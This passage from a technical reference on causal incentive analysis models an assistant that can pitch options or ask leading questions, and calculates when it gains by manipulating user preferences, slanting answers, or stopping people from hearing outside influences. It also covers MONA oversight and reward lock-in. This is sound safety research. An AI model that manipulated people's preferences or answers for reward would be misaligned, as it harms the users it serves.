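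Other considerations can also outweigh the incentive. Suppose the original, persuasive pitch comes with a discount that costs the assistant 0.3. Pitching then earns 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, so the assistant serves a plainly for 0.5. The incentive remains, because the assistant would earn 0.75 if it could change the preference in the same way without the discount. It would pitch if the discount cost less than 0.25. An instrumental control incentive therefore shows that the agent's influence on the preference bears on its payoff, but not that the agent will change the preference.

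### Why one variable cannot carry both incentives

For a single decision, no variable can have both value of information and an instrumental control incentive. Observations come before the decision and its effects come after, so value of information applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, while an instrumental control incentive can exist only on variables that it does affect.

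This result follows entirely from the order of events in time and the rule that a diagram cannot contain cycles, so it holds before anyone specifies a payoff. It does not show that an assistant with a reason to learn a preference has no reason to change it.

Without the rule, the assistant could observe Θ1 before deciding whether to pitch, which can lead to a contradiction. Suppose it pitches to people who prefer b and serves a without a pitch to people who prefer a. If it observes that a persuadable person prefers b, it pitches, and the person prefers a. If it observes that the person prefers a, it does not pitch, and the person prefers b, so either observation would be wrong.

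Shachter and Heckerman restrict the value of revelation because a decision-maker cannot observe a variable before making a decision that might affect it. They make an exception if every intervention that could affect the variable is set to "idle", in which case the decision-maker learns what the variable is when nobody interferes with it.

In everyday speech, "the person's preference" can mean what they wanted before the assistant acted or what they want afterwards. We can represent both the incentive to learn the preference and the incentive to change it in two ways. We can give the earlier and later preferences separate nodes in the diagram, or we can treat how the preference responds to the assistant's actions as something the assistant could observe.

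### The preference before and the preference after

The preference can be split into two nodes, Θ0 before the assistant acts and Θ1 afterwards. Θ0 and the decision both have arrows to Θ1, and Θ1 and the decision both have arrows to the payoff. Θ0 can have value of information, and Θ1 can have an instrumental control incentive.

The two incentives affect each other. Without the pitch, observing the preference was worth 0.3. With the pitch, the assistant earns 0.75 without observing anything. If it observes Θ0, it serves a to those who prefer a and b to those who prefer b. Serving b to the second group earns 0.6, while pitching a to them earns only 0.5 on average because half of them are not persuadable. The assistant then earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 overall, so observing Θ0 is now worth only 0.05.

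More generally, if the pitch persuades a fraction r of those who prefer b, observing Θ0 is worth

0.5 × (0.6 − r) when r is below 0.6, and nothing when r is higher.

An assistant that can persuade more than 60 per cent of these people does best by pitching *a* to everyone, so it gains nothing from learning what they originally wanted. The graph is the same for every value of *r*, so it cannot show this trade-off.

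Information can also reduce influence. At r = 0.5, the uninformed assistant changes the preferences of a quarter of the population, while the informed one changes nobody's. When the informed assistant sees that someone prefers b, it still has an instrumental control incentive on Θ1, but the incentive is now a reason to leave the preference alone. If it served b but the person's preference were what it would have been after a pitch, it would earn 0.3 on average instead of 0.6.

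### Knowing how someone would respond

Decision analysts often imagine a clairvoyant who can answer any question about an uncertain variable before the decision-maker acts. If a person is persuadable, Θ1 depends on whether the assistant pitches, so before the assistant chooses, the clairvoyant can only say what Θ1 would be after each action. That list is the person's response function. Shachter and Heckerman call it a mapping variable because it maps every possible setting of a variable's causes to the resulting value.

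The running example has three response functions:

| Type of person | Share | Prefers if served plainly | Prefers after a pitch | Best action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on a | 1/2 | a | a | Serve a | 1 |
| Persuadable | 1/4 | b | a | Pitch a | 1 |
| Settled on b | 1/4 | b | b | Serve b | 0.6 |

The pitch changes a persuadable person's preference, but not whether they were persuadable. The decision therefore doesn't affect the response function, so a link from the response function to the decision creates no cycle, and its value of information is well defined. An assistant that observed the response function would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. This observation is worth 0.15, three times as much as observing Θ0.

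The additional 0.1 comes entirely from knowing whom to persuade. An assistant that observes only Θ0 gives everyone what they originally wanted, while one that observes the response function pitches to everyone it can persuade and serves b to the rest. Knowledge of how people respond is still information in the formal sense, but here the assistant uses it to change their preferences more efficiently.

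Shachter and Heckerman use mapping variables to put influence diagrams in canonical form. Every uncertain variable that responds to a decision becomes a deterministic function of its parents, including its mapping variable. An earlier paper on this approach, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, shows that diagrams in this form, unlike ordinary influence diagrams, support counterfactual reasoning.

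In their structural models, Everitt and colleagues also assign functions to variables upstream of the decision, because they need those functions to define how an agent reacts to its surroundings.

Real agents rarely observe a whole response function. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013) notes that mapping variables "cannot be fully observed" in general. A person either hears the pitch or does not, so only one of the two resulting preferences occurs. Suppose an experimenter pitches to a random half of a large group and finds that 75 per cent of them prefer a, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The three types in the table would produce these figures, but so would a population in which a quarter are settled on a, half are persuadable, and a quarter are contrary, preferring a unless somebody pitches it. In that population, an assistant that knew each person's response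 function could always get a match on a and earn 1, so the knowledge would be worth 0.25 instead of 0.15, and the experiment cannot show which value is right.

Measuring each person's preference before and after a pitch would help show whether the pitch changed it, provided that the preference would otherwise have stayed the same and that the first measurement did not affect it. Overall shares can stay the same even when individual preferences change, as they would if a pitch drove as many people away from a as it won over. The preferences would still be responsive to the pitch, because Shachter and Heckerman call a variable unresponsive to a decision only if, in every possible state of the world, it has the same value whatever the decision.

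### Reacting to a preference

An agent can respond to a preference without having any influence over it. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to X if forcing X to some other value, while holding the policy fixed, would change what the agent does. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A graph with one decision admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction has a path of arrows from X to the decision.

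If people truthfully tell the assistant what they prefer and it cannot pitch, it has a response incentive on Θ0, because someone with the other preference would have given the other answer and received the other option. Observing Θ0 directly would be worth nothing, since the answer already reveals it. If the assistant hears no answer, observing Θ0 is worth 0.3, but there is no response incentive because the preference cannot affect the decision.

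Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university that predicts applicants' grades from the high school they attended. In their hypothetical population, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and so their grades. An accurate predictor responds to race through the school, even though learning an applicant's race would not improve its predictions. If the university stops using the school as an input, the response incentive disappears, but learning an applicant's race would then improve the predictions.

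Designers often want an assistant to have response incentives, for example on a command to shut down. They would also want it to respond to what people originally prefer. But response incentives are not always benign, because an assistant that observes response functions responds to persuadable people by persuading them.

### Changing a preference as a side effect

An agent may also change a preference without gaining anything from the change. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a recommender whose persuasive videos are the ones users would click on anyway. The videos may change what users want, even if the recommender gets all its clicks from the preferences users had before.

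Carey's impact incentive covers both this case and deliberate influence. It compares the agent with a baseline policy that the analyst chooses. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X more than some threshold distance from its value under the baseline, for at least one setting of the noise. A graph admits an impact incentive on X exactly when both X and some utility node are downstream of the decision. X need not lead to utility. The printed definition restricts X to variables that the decision does not affect, which must be a slip, because the graphical test requires X to be downstream of the decision.

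Suppose, for example, that the assistant has no pitch and its payoff depends on Θ0, the preference people arrive with. It serves a, and half of those who prefer b then acquire a taste for a, too late to affect the payoff. The assistant has no instrumental control incentive on Θ1, the later preference, because no path leads from Θ1 to the payoff. It does have an impact incentive on Θ1 if the baseline is serving b, which doesn't change preferences, but not if the baseline is serving a.

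Whether an effect counts as instrumental or as a side effect can depend on what the analyst includes in the agent. Carey considers a Q-learner, a system that learns to predict the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. If the whole system is the agent and reward is its utility, the state its action brings about lies on the path from action to utility, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the action, and its utility is the predicted reward, there is no path through that state, and the effect on it counts as a side effect. The machine is the same in both models, and its influence on the state may be just as finely tuned to reward.

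Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that an agent's lack of incentive to change one variable is little reassurance if another variable can act as its proxy. A recommender with no incentive to change opinions may still have an incentive to change something closely tied to them, and may end up choosing the same posts as a recommender that does have an incentive to change opinions.

### Intention compared with incentive

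In 2018, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention that is relevant to blame. As Carey presents it, the test compares the policy the agent chose with an alternative that would have earned less. Suppose X were guaranteed to turn out as it does under the chosen policy, whichever policy the agent followed. If the alternative would then earn at least as much as the chosen policy, the agent rejected the alternative because of the agent's effect on X, and so intended that effect. If several variables must be guaranteed together, the set must include only the variables needed for the alternative to do as well.

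By this test, the assistant with the free, persuasive pitch intends to change people's preferences, because serving *a* plainly would also earn 0.75 if those preferences were guaranteed to come out as they do after the pitch. With the irritating pitch, it intends to preserve them, because pitching would be just as good if they were guaranteed to stay as they are.

The discount distinguishes intention from incentive. The assistant serves *a* plainly because that earns 0.5, while the persuasive pitch would earn 0.45. If preferences were guaranteed to stay as they are under plain serving, pitching would earn only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the assistant would still serve plainly. Its choice is therefore due to the cost of pitching, without which pitching would earn 0.75, and not to its effect on preferences. The assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the preference but no intention to influence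 it.

| Case | Best action | Instrumental control incentive on Θ1 | Intention towards Θ1 | Impact on Θ1 relative to serving b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, persuasive pitch | Pitch a | Yes | To change it | Yes |
| Irritating pitch | Serve a plainly | Yes | To preserve it | No |
| Persuasive pitch costing 0.3 | Serve a plainly | Yes | None | No |
| Acquired taste, payoff depends on Θ0 | Serve a | No | None | Yes |

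A graph alone cannot distinguish the first three cases. Carey proves that intention and the instrumental control incentive have the same graphical test, a path from the decision through X to utility, so telling them apart requires probabilities and payoffs.

Carey also proposes a reversed test that comes closer to the instrumental control incentive. It keeps the agent's chosen policy but gives X the value it would have had under the alternative policy. If the chosen policy then does no better than the alternative, its advantage depended on its effect on X. This test requires the whole advantage to disappear, whereas an instrumental control incentive requires only that utility change.

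Intention also depends on what the agent believes, so a recommender that represents its users' opinions as fixed cannot intend to change them. But the incentive depends on how the world works. If the recommender's posts do change opinions and earn clicks by doing so, the incentive still exists, and training that rewards clicks can favour those posts.

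## A question that both reveals and changes a preference

So far the assistant has made a single decision about which option to serve and whether to include a pitch. If it can ask a question first, it makes two decisions. The person answers after hearing the question but before being served, so the question may already have changed the preference that the assistant would use to choose what to serve.

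### The diagram with two decisions

Let Q be the first decision, in which the assistant asks nothing, asks a neutral question or asks a leading question. A neutral question only reveals the preference. A leading question also turns some people who prefer b into people who prefer a. Θ0 is the preference before Q, and Θ1 is the preference after it. R is the person's answer, which is blank if the assistant asks nothing. A is the option the assistant then serves, and U is the payoff. The diagram has eight arrows:

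- Θ0 → Θ1 and Q → Θ1, because the later preference depends on the earlier one and perhaps on the question.
- Θ1 → R and Q → R, because the answer depends on what the person wants when they answer and on what the assistant asked.
- R → A and Q → A, which are information links. The assistant hears the answer and remembers which question it asked.
- Θ1 → U and A → U, because the payoff depends on whether the option suits the person who receives it.

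On the information path, Q → R → A → U, the question produces an answer, and the answer changes what the assistant serves. On the control path, Q → Θ1 → U, the question changes what the person wants and so how much any option pleases them. A longer path, Q → Θ1 → R → A → U, combines the two, since a changed preference also changes the answer.

No variable can have both value of information and an instrumental control incentive for the same decision. This holds for the question Q and the service A when each is considered separately. But Θ1 comes after Q and before A, so it can have an instrumental control incentive for Q and value of information for A.

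### What each question earns

As in the running example, the payoffs are 1 for a match on a, 0.6 for a match on b and 0 otherwise, and half of all people prefer each option at the start. Suppose that answers match the person's current preference, Θ1, 90 per cent of the time, and that the leading question makes half of those who prefer b prefer a instead. The calculations with these numbers in this section are this reference's own and do not describe any real assistant.

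If the assistant asks nothing, it serves a to everyone and earns 0.50. After a neutral question, it does best to serve whatever the person says, which earns

0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.45 + 0.27 = 0.72.

After a leading question, three quarters of people prefer a, and serving what they say earns

0.75 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.675 + 0.135 = 0.81.

The assistant still does better by believing people who answer "b". They make up 30 per cent of the population after the leading question, and three quarters of them do prefer b, above the 62.5 per cent the assistant needs before it serves b.

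By these figures, Θ1 has both properties. If the assistant could see Θ1 before serving, it would ask the leading question, never make a mistake and earn 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90. That is 0.09 more than the 0.81 it earns without seeing Θ1, so observing Θ1 is worth 0.09 to the service decision. If the assistant kept the leading question and the rule of serving what people say, but each person had the preference they would have had after a neutral question, the payoff would fall from 0.81 to 0.72. The question therefore has an instrumental control incentive on Θ1.

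### Which preference counts

All of this assumes that the payoff depends on Θ1. If it depends on Θ0 instead, the arrow Θ0 → U replaces Θ1 → U. A neutral question still yields 0.72, because it doesn't change the preference, but the leading question now yields less. People who preferred a from the start contribute 0.45, as before. A quarter of the population switched from b to a, and they ask for b only by mistake, 10 per cent of the time. Another quarter still prefer b and ask for it 90 per cent of the time. Together these two groups contribute (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) × 0.6 = 0.15, which brings the total to 0.60.

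| | If Θ1 counts | If Θ0 counts |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neutral question | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Leading question | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The leading question is best if only the later preference counts, and the neutral question is best if only the earlier one does. If the payoff is a weighted average of the two, the leading question is best when the later preference has more than 4/7 of the weight.

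Even when only Θ0 counts, asking the leading question is 0.10 better than asking nothing. An assistant with no neutral question available would therefore still ask the leading one, even though it changes the preferences of a quarter of the population, because the assistant learns about everyone else's.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same kind of disagreement over many steps. In their model, a person's reward function can change from one step to the next, partly because of what the AI system does. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have. In one of their examples, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates the first such item at −100, but after his conversion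 he rates each further item at 100. If each item counts at the rating Bob gives it at the time, the best policy over more than two steps is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy content, but if only his original ratings count, the best policy is never to show him any.

The numbers alone may not determine which ratings should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can seem desirable if we change the story in Bob's case but keep the mathematics. This seems true of the assistant too. Option a could be a vegetable dish that people learn to enjoy or a cigarette, and the leading question would earn 0.81 and 0.60 in both cases.

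### Changing the answer without changing the preference

Some questions change people's answers but not their preferences. Suppose a slanted question of this kind makes half of those who prefer b answer as if they preferred a, perhaps out of politeness. The question affects the response directly (Q → R), and Θ1 is the same as Θ0.

After the slanted question, 70 per cent of people say "a", the same share as after the leading question, compared with 50 per cent after a neutral one. An experiment that only counted answers could not distinguish the slanted question from the leading one. But the slanted question earns only 0.60, whichever preference counts, because a quarter of the population now mostly ask for something they do not want. Measuring satisfaction afterwards would distinguish the two, since 90 per cent of people get what they currently want after the leading question and only 70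 per cent after the slanted one.

An assistant whose payoff depends on the preference itself, early or late, has no reason to slant its question, because a slanted question earns it 0.12 less than a neutral one. It does have an instrumental control incentive on the answer, but the incentive is to keep the answer accurate, which benefits the assistant only by letting it serve the human better.

The result changes if the assistant's reward depends on the answer. Suppose it gets 1 for serving a to someone who said "a" and 0.6 for serving b to someone who said "b". A neutral question then yields 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, while the slanted question yields 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. The leading question also yields 0.88, so the assistant gets the same reward for changing what people want as for changing only what they say they want.

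### Dividing the leading question's gain

When Θ1 counts, asking the leading question yields 0.31 more than asking nothing. We might ask how much of this gain comes from learning the preference and how much from changing it.

We can add the information first or the change first. A neutral question provides the answer without changing the preference, and raises the payoff from 0.50 to 0.72, a gain of 0.22. Adding the change raises it to 0.81, a further gain of 0.09. To add the change first, we can assume that the assistant asks the leading question but cannot hear the reply. It then serves a to everyone, and the payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain of 0.25. Hearing the reply adds only 0.06. Information is therefore worth 0.22 and control 0.09 if information is added first, but 0.06 and 0.25 if control is added first.

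The average payoff for each type of person shows where the difference arises. A movable person is one whose preference the leading question would change if they preferred b.

| Type of person | Share | Neither | Information only | Control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a | 1/2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Prefers b, movable | 1/4 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Prefers b, not movable | 1/4 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
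| Everyone | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Information adds the same amount with or without control for everyone except the movable people who prefer b. The assistant can please them either by learning that they want b or by making them want a, and doing one leaves less to gain from the other. The gains from information and control separately add up to 1.54 per person in this group, but the two together bring only 0.90. Because the group is a quarter of the population, this difference of 0.64 per person accounts for the whole 0.16 by which 0.22 + 0.25 exceeds 0.31.

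Information and control are partial substitutes, so there is no unique way to split the 0.31 between them. Averaging over the two orders in which they can be added, as the Shapley value in game theory does, assigns 0.14 to information and 0.17 to control, but other conventions for sharing the overlap would give different splits. The test for the instrumental control incentive gives 0.09 because it lets the assistant keep using the answer, so it measures only what control adds to information. Reporting 0.09 as the whole value of control would be misleading.

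The question also observes and sets Θ0 imperfectly. In the running example, observing Θ0 perfectly is worth 0.3 and setting it is worth 0.5, but the question alone achieves 0.22 and 0.25 respectively. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* treats observation and control as two kinds of intervention on a decision problem. It gives imperfect interventions a quality between 0 and 1, partly because a perfect intervention may be very valuable when a somewhat imperfect one is not. With the neutral question, for example, if answers are correct with probability r, serving what people say they prefer yields 0.8r. This exceeds the 0.50 expected without asking only when r is above 0.625, so answers that are right 60 per cent of the time are worth nothing.

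Strong influence can make the answer worthless here, as it did with the pitch. This happens once the leading question changes the preference of more than about 69 per cent of those who prefer b. Above that threshold, the assistant still asks the question but does not need the answer.

### A reason to keep preferences as they were

Making the payoff depend on Θ0 removes the control path Q → Θ1 → U, but the incentive on Θ1 remains because of the path Q → Θ1 → R → A → U. The person answers according to Θ1, and the assistant uses the answer to guess Θ0.

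The assistant's best choice is now the neutral question, which has a payoff of 0.72. The nested counterfactual keeps that question but gives each person the preference they would have had after the leading question, and the payoff falls to 0.60. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive on Θ1, namely to keep it close to Θ0 so that the answer remains good evidence of what the person originally wanted.

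In this example the incentive only leads the assistant to ask a neutral question, which is fairly harmless. It could have less welcome effects if the assistant had more options. Suppose a friend's recommendation would change the preference of half the people who prefer b before the assistant could ask them a question. A neutral question would then give a payoff of 0.60, and the assistant could gain up to 0.12 by preventing people from hearing the friend. In this diagram the incentive lasts only until the person answers, because later changes to the preference don't affect the service or the payoff.

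The incentive also depends on the answer being useful. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) state that an agent can intentionally manipulate a variable to obtain an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the variable to the outcome, and every later decision on that path has a material observation on it. On the path Q → Θ1 → R → A → U, that observation is the answer, R. If the assistant served *a* whatever people said, it would have no reason to preserve their preferences or ask about them.

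Carey finds a related effect with impact measures, which penalise an agent for moving a variable away from a baseline. The penalty gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable, because the agent gains by keeping it near the baseline.

Carroll and colleagues also warn that optimising for a person's initial wants does not remove every problem of influence. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his ratings, the best policy by those ratings is to keep showing him conspiracy content, which keeps him as he is. They call this reward lock-in. The mechanism differs from the assistant's, which gains by keeping people the same because it still has to find out what they wanted. Bob's system already has his initial ratings, and his later preferences don't affect its score, so keeping him the same is a side effect on the definitions used here.

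### Knowing who is movable

With the pitch, it was useful to know whom the assistant could persuade. Knowing this can also be useful with a leading question, but only if the later preference counts.

Suppose half of all people are movable, independently of what they prefer, and the leading question changes the preference of every movable person who prefers b. Across the whole population, the question works as it did before, but asking it now also reduces what the assistant earns by 0.12, perhaps because it takes longer. An assistant that cannot tell who is movable would earn 0.81 − 0.12 = 0.69 by asking everyone the leading question, so it asks everyone the neutral question and earns 0.72.

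If the assistant knows who is movable before it asks, and Θ1 counts, it can save the leading question for them. Every movable person then prefers a, so the assistant serves them a without needing their answer and earns 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. It asks everyone else the neutral question and earns 0.72. The average is

0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.80,

so knowing who is movable is worth 0.08.

If Θ0 counts, knowing who is movable is worth nothing, because the assistant asks everyone the neutral question either way. After the leading question, a movable person's answer reveals nothing about what they originally wanted, so the assistant would get 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38 from them instead of the 0.72 it gets with the neutral question. For people who are not movable, the leading question reveals the same information as the neutral one but carries a larger deduction.

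Knowing whether a person is movable would also be worth nothing if Θ1 counted but no leading question existed, because being movable affects neither how likely a person is to prefer a nor how reliable their answer is. All of the 0.08 therefore depends on the assistant's ability to change preferences and on an objective that rewards it for doing so. This knowledge complements control, whereas information about the preference partly substitutes for it.

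The value of knowing who is movable depends on the cost of the leading question. At zero cost, the assistant asks everyone, and the knowledge adds 0.05 because the assistant then knows whose answers to ignore. The value rises to 0.095 at a cost of 0.09, where asking everyone stops being worthwhile. It falls to zero at a cost of 0.28, where leading even a movable person is no longer worthwhile.

### Value of information over several decisions

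These results come from particular numbers. Van Merwijk and colleagues give the main result on what the graph alone can show about value of information when an agent makes several decisions. Their criterion is complete for soluble diagrams.

Solubility is a condition on memory. To test it, give each decision an extra parent that stands for the rule the agent follows there. The diagram is soluble if the decisions can go in an order such that, for each decision Dⁱ,

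Π^{<i} ⊥ U(Dⁱ) | Fa(Dⁱ),

where Π^{<i} stands for the rules at earlier decisions, U(Dⁱ) for the utility nodes that Dⁱ can affect, and Fa(Dⁱ) for Dⁱ together with its observations. Some agents that forget part of what they knew still meet this condition.

The asking assistant meets the condition because of the link Q → A. Once it knows which question it asked, knowing the rule it used to choose that question adds no information. Without the link, the path from the rule through Q and Θ1 to U would be open. The link matters because the right way to read an answer can depend on the question. If a question changed the preference of four in five people who preferred b, only half of those who answered "b" would want b, and the assistant should serve them option a. An assistant that had forgotten its question would have to consider how it usually chooses questions.

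With the link in place, the criterion gives the expected results. The answer R is connected to the payoff through Θ1, so the minimal reduction keeps the link from R to A, and R can have value of information. The same is true of Θ1 if we add a link from Θ1 to A.

Proving that every surviving link can be valuable is harder with two decisions than with one, because the agent may be able to leave the first decision's task to the second. Suppose the payoff is 1 if the agent's final output matches a coin. If the agent can see the coin at the second decision, it doesn't need to see it at the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by adding a second task. Chance produces two hidden bits, and the agent's first choice determines which one it sees at the second decision. It earns an extra point if its final output correctly names a bit and its position. To earn that point reliably, it has to report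 the position it was shown, which reveals its first choice. The payoff can then require the first choice to match the coin, so the agent has to see the coin before making that choice. Their proof extends this idea to any number of decisions by building a tree of such tasks.

They also apply the criterion to a setting where a human suggests an action at each step and an AI system decides what to do. The criterion removes no links from the diagram, so every suggestion can have value of information. The same holds if the human's actions change the environment directly, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the human and the AI system share a reward that only the human knows.

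### When the agent forgets

The criterion does not cover diagrams that fail the memory condition, or the value of remembering one's own earlier decision. That memory has no value to an assistant that chooses its question without observing anything, but it can help one that sees who is movable before it asks and no longer has that information when it serves.

If the assistant remembers which question it asked, it can still earn 0.80. It leads only movable people, so if it remembers asking a leading question, it knows that the person now prefers a. If it forgets the question as well, it has only the answer to rely on. Its best policy is still to lead only movable people, but it now gives everyone what they say they prefer and earns 0.81 − 0.06 = 0.75, where 0.06 is the penalty for leading half the population. Remembering the question is therefore worth 0.05, because the assistant can infer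 from it what it knew when it chose the question.

Carey and colleagues give a simpler example. An agent sees a coin flip before making its first decision, but when it makes its second, it can see only the first decision. The payoff is 1 if the second decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. If the agent copies the coin in its first decision, remembering that decision raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1.

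For diagrams like this, the strongest known test for useless observations comes from Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim in 2020. Any observation the test identifies as useless is useless, but nobody has shown that it finds all of them. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary across a wide class of graphs. This means that if the condition fails for every observation in such a graph, then each observation is valuable for some choice of numbers. They could not prove the same for the remaining conditions, and they present graphs on which value is difficult to establish and that might be counterexamples.

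### Is there a matching criterion for control?

The single-decision criterion for control still applies if we treat the whole plan of asking and serving as one decision. The best plan still earns 0.81, and the graph still shows an instrumental control incentive on Θ1. But R and Θ1 are now downstream of the only decision, so neither can have value of information. The analysis therefore no longer shows that the assistant would gain by seeing Θ1 before it serves.

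If we instead fix how the assistant serves and analyse only the question, the result depends on which rule we fix. When Θ1 counts, changing preferences gains 0.09 if the assistant serves what people say and 0.25 if it serves a to everyone. When Θ0 counts, the assistant has a reason to preserve preferences under the first rule, and no incentive to change or preserve them under the second. In the post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the single-decision criterion only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change being considered. An assistant's service rule usually would adapt, because otherwise the assistant could not benefit from a new answer.

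Carey's thesis deals with this dependence by defining four versions of an incentive. At a given decision, the incentive may be present for every optimal policy, for at least one optimal policy, for every policy, or for at least one policy. In his example, an agent sets the two dials of a combination lock that opens only at 9-9. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial if it sets the first to 9, as every optimal policy does, but not if it sets the first to 8, because the second dial then makes no difference. The incentive is therefore present for every optimal policy but not for every policy. The assistant's incentive to preserve Θ1 when Θ0 counts is of the same kind, since it disappears if the assistant ignores the answer.

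Carey proves that the single-decision graphical tests can rule out all four versions of an instrumental control incentive. The analyst replaces every other decision with a chance node and looks for a path from the remaining decision through the variable to utility. If there is no such path, the agent has none of the four incentives on that variable.

A path shows only that the incentive is possible under some policy at the other decisions, and that policy may be a foolish one. For example, the assistant may have a note of an answer it has already heard. The path Q → R → note → A → U passes the test, so the question appears to admit a control incentive on the note. But whatever the numbers, some optimal policy ignores the note, and changing the note has no effect under that policy, so the incentive can't be present for every optimal policy.

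Removing the links from useless observations before looking for paths would deal with the note. The test for instrumental control did not need this pruning with one decision, but it matters with two because a path can pass through the other decision. None of these works establishes whether the pruned test would be complete. Van Merwijk and colleagues list value of control and instrumental control incentives among the concepts to which future work might extend their methods, so control still lacks a proven counterpart to their criterion when there are several decisions.

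For now, researchers apply the single-decision result one action at a time. *MONA* (2025) does this for a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. Its theorem states that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every state and reward after an action, whereas a MONA agent has one only on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The claim that a MONA agent has no such incentive on later states is more secure than the claims that incentives are present. It follows from missing paths in the graph, while the criterion behind the proof establishes only that the graph allows the other incentives. A preference that changes as soon as a person hears a question would belong to the immediate state, so even a MONA agent could have an incentive to control it.

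## How beliefs move when actions inform and influence over many steps

An assistant that serves the same person every day can use one answer many times. If its question changes what the person wants, the assistant may benefit from that change many times too. To plan ahead, it must track what it believes about the preference. Each action can alter that belief both by changing the preference and by producing evidence about it.

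### The assistance POMDP

The usual model of such an assistant is the assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here s is the visible state of the environment, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ is a reward parameter that only the human knows, such as the tests that a program should pass or the option a person prefers. The assistant's policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on θ.

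*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the human and the assistant as two players who must coordinate their strategies. A planner for the pair must choose a rule that gives the human's action for each possible preference θ. With two replies to choose from, there are four such rules for two preferences and 1,024 for ten. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already has full information. In the resulting solutions, the human acts to teach the assistant, and the assistant interprets the human's actions as teaching.

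The problem is simpler if we take the human's behaviour as given. Finding the best assistant then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this result to Rohin Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In this assistance POMDP, the parameter θ is the hidden part of the state, and the human's actions are evidence about it.

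The assistant does not need to store its whole history. It can replace the history with a belief b, which gives the probability of each θ in the light of everything observed so far. The best expected total reward from step t onwards then satisfies the Bellman equation

V_t(s, b) = max over a of { r(s, b, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | s, b, a) V_{t+1}(s′, b′) }.

Here a is the assistant's action and r is the immediate reward it expects under its current belief. The observation o includes the human's action and the new visible state s′, and b′ is the updated belief. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

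The equation contains no bonus for learning, so a question that brings no immediate reward is worth asking only if the resulting belief b′ leads to better choices later. That prospect can be enough to make an agent ask questions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites an experiment in which neural networks trained on an assistance game developed ways to seek information and answer questions.

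The equation also accounts for questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the preference is fixed, answers match it 90 per cent of the time, and errors are independent. After one "a", the assistant believes with probability 0.9 that the person prefers a. A second neutral question is worthless by itself, because even a "b" would only return the belief to 0.5, where the assistant still serves a. But if the assistant can ask twice more, two replies of "b" would lower the belief to 0.1, and it would serve b. The chance to ask both questions is worth about 0.04 per service, but an assistant that considered only the next question would ask neither.

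Exact beliefs can be computed for two possible preferences but not for many. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible houses they have in mind. A simulated human needed 200 building actions when working alone and 203 with an assistant trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their own method uses a neural network's predictions of rewards and human actions to search for good moves. It reduced the human's actions to 158, and the assistant completed 27 per cent of the goal. In one example, the assistant built walls too high, then removed the extra blocks itself after seeing the human break one.

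These methods assume a known or simulated human. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues instead study learning over repeated interactions in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. They measure the reward lost while learning as "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and what the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned.

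### Prediction and correction

The step from b to b′ has two parts. In the prediction part, the assistant works out how its action has changed the preference. If T(θ′ | θ, a) is the probability that preference θ becomes θ′ after action a, the predicted belief is

b⁻(θ′) = Σ_θ T(θ′ | θ, a) b(θ).

In the correction part, the assistant hears an answer o and applies Bayes' rule:

b′(θ′) = P(o | θ′, a) b⁻(θ′) / P(o | b, a).

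The action therefore affects T if it changes what people want, and P(o | θ′, a) if it changes how they answer. The three questions in the running example have the following effects on the probability that the person currently prefers a.

| Question | Before | After prediction | After the answer "a" | After the answer "b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
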